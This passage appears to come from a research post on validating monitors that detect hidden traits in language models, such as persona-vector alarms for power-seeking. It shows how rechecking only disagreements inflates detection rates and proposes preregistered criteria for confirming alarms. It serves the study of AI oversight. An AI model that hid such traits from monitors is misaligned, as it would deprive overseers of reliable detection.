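Of 1,000 models, 200 have a trait. An ordinary behavioural test finds 100 of them and raises no false alarms. The monitor is worthless because it flags half of all models at random. It flags 50 of the 100 models that the test found, a detection rate of 50%. It also flags 450 of the 900 models that passed the test, including 50 that have the trait.

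If researchers now apply a perfect test to the disagreements alone, they discover those 50 and credit them to the monitor. Its detection rate appears to rise to

$$\frac{50+50}{100+50} = 67\%$$

although it is still guessing. The other 50 models with a hidden trait passed both tests, so nobody looked at them again. Counting them brings the rate back to 100/200, or 50%. The researchers don't have to re-examine every model to correct this. They could test a random fifth of the 450 models that passed both tests, find about 10 with the trait, and multiply by five.

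The FDA accordingly requires checks on at least some of the cases where the tests agree, using a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing the truth. No such standard exists for a model's traits, so the best substitute is probably a wider set of behavioural tests. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe how to combine several imperfect tests by a rule that researchers set in advance and that leaves out the test under evaluation. Applied to persona vectors, this suggests four conditions for counting an apparent false positive as a true detection:

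1. **The researchers choose the extra tests before they see the readings.** They specify the cues, the reasoning settings and the behaviour that would count. For a power-seeking alarm, that behaviour has to be power-seeking.
2. **They give the same tests to models that the monitor did not flag.** These should include matched controls, and whoever scores the answers should not know which models the monitor flagged.
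3. **The flagged model shows the trait more than its control does.** The difference has to hold up on new questions, because ten independent tests with a 5% error rate have a 40% chance of producing at least one spurious result.
4. **The alarm counts as false if the tests find nothing.** The researchers also report how large a change the tests could have missed. If a later test does reveal the trait, they can correct the label for that model, but they have to apply the new test to the others as well.

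The Qwen model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice comes close to meeting these conditions. Kaplan ran the tests with reasoning off only after seeing the readings and the unchanged answers, but he fixed the main comparison in advance and tested the whole series, including the control. A replication with new questions and several training runs would strengthen the case.

The seven-trait monitor raised five false alarms, all in runs that later became dangerous. The models kept training after the alarms, so their later behaviour doesn't show that the trait was already present. To find out, researchers would have to test the flagged checkpoints with cues from the training data, along with unflagged checkpoints from the same stage of training.
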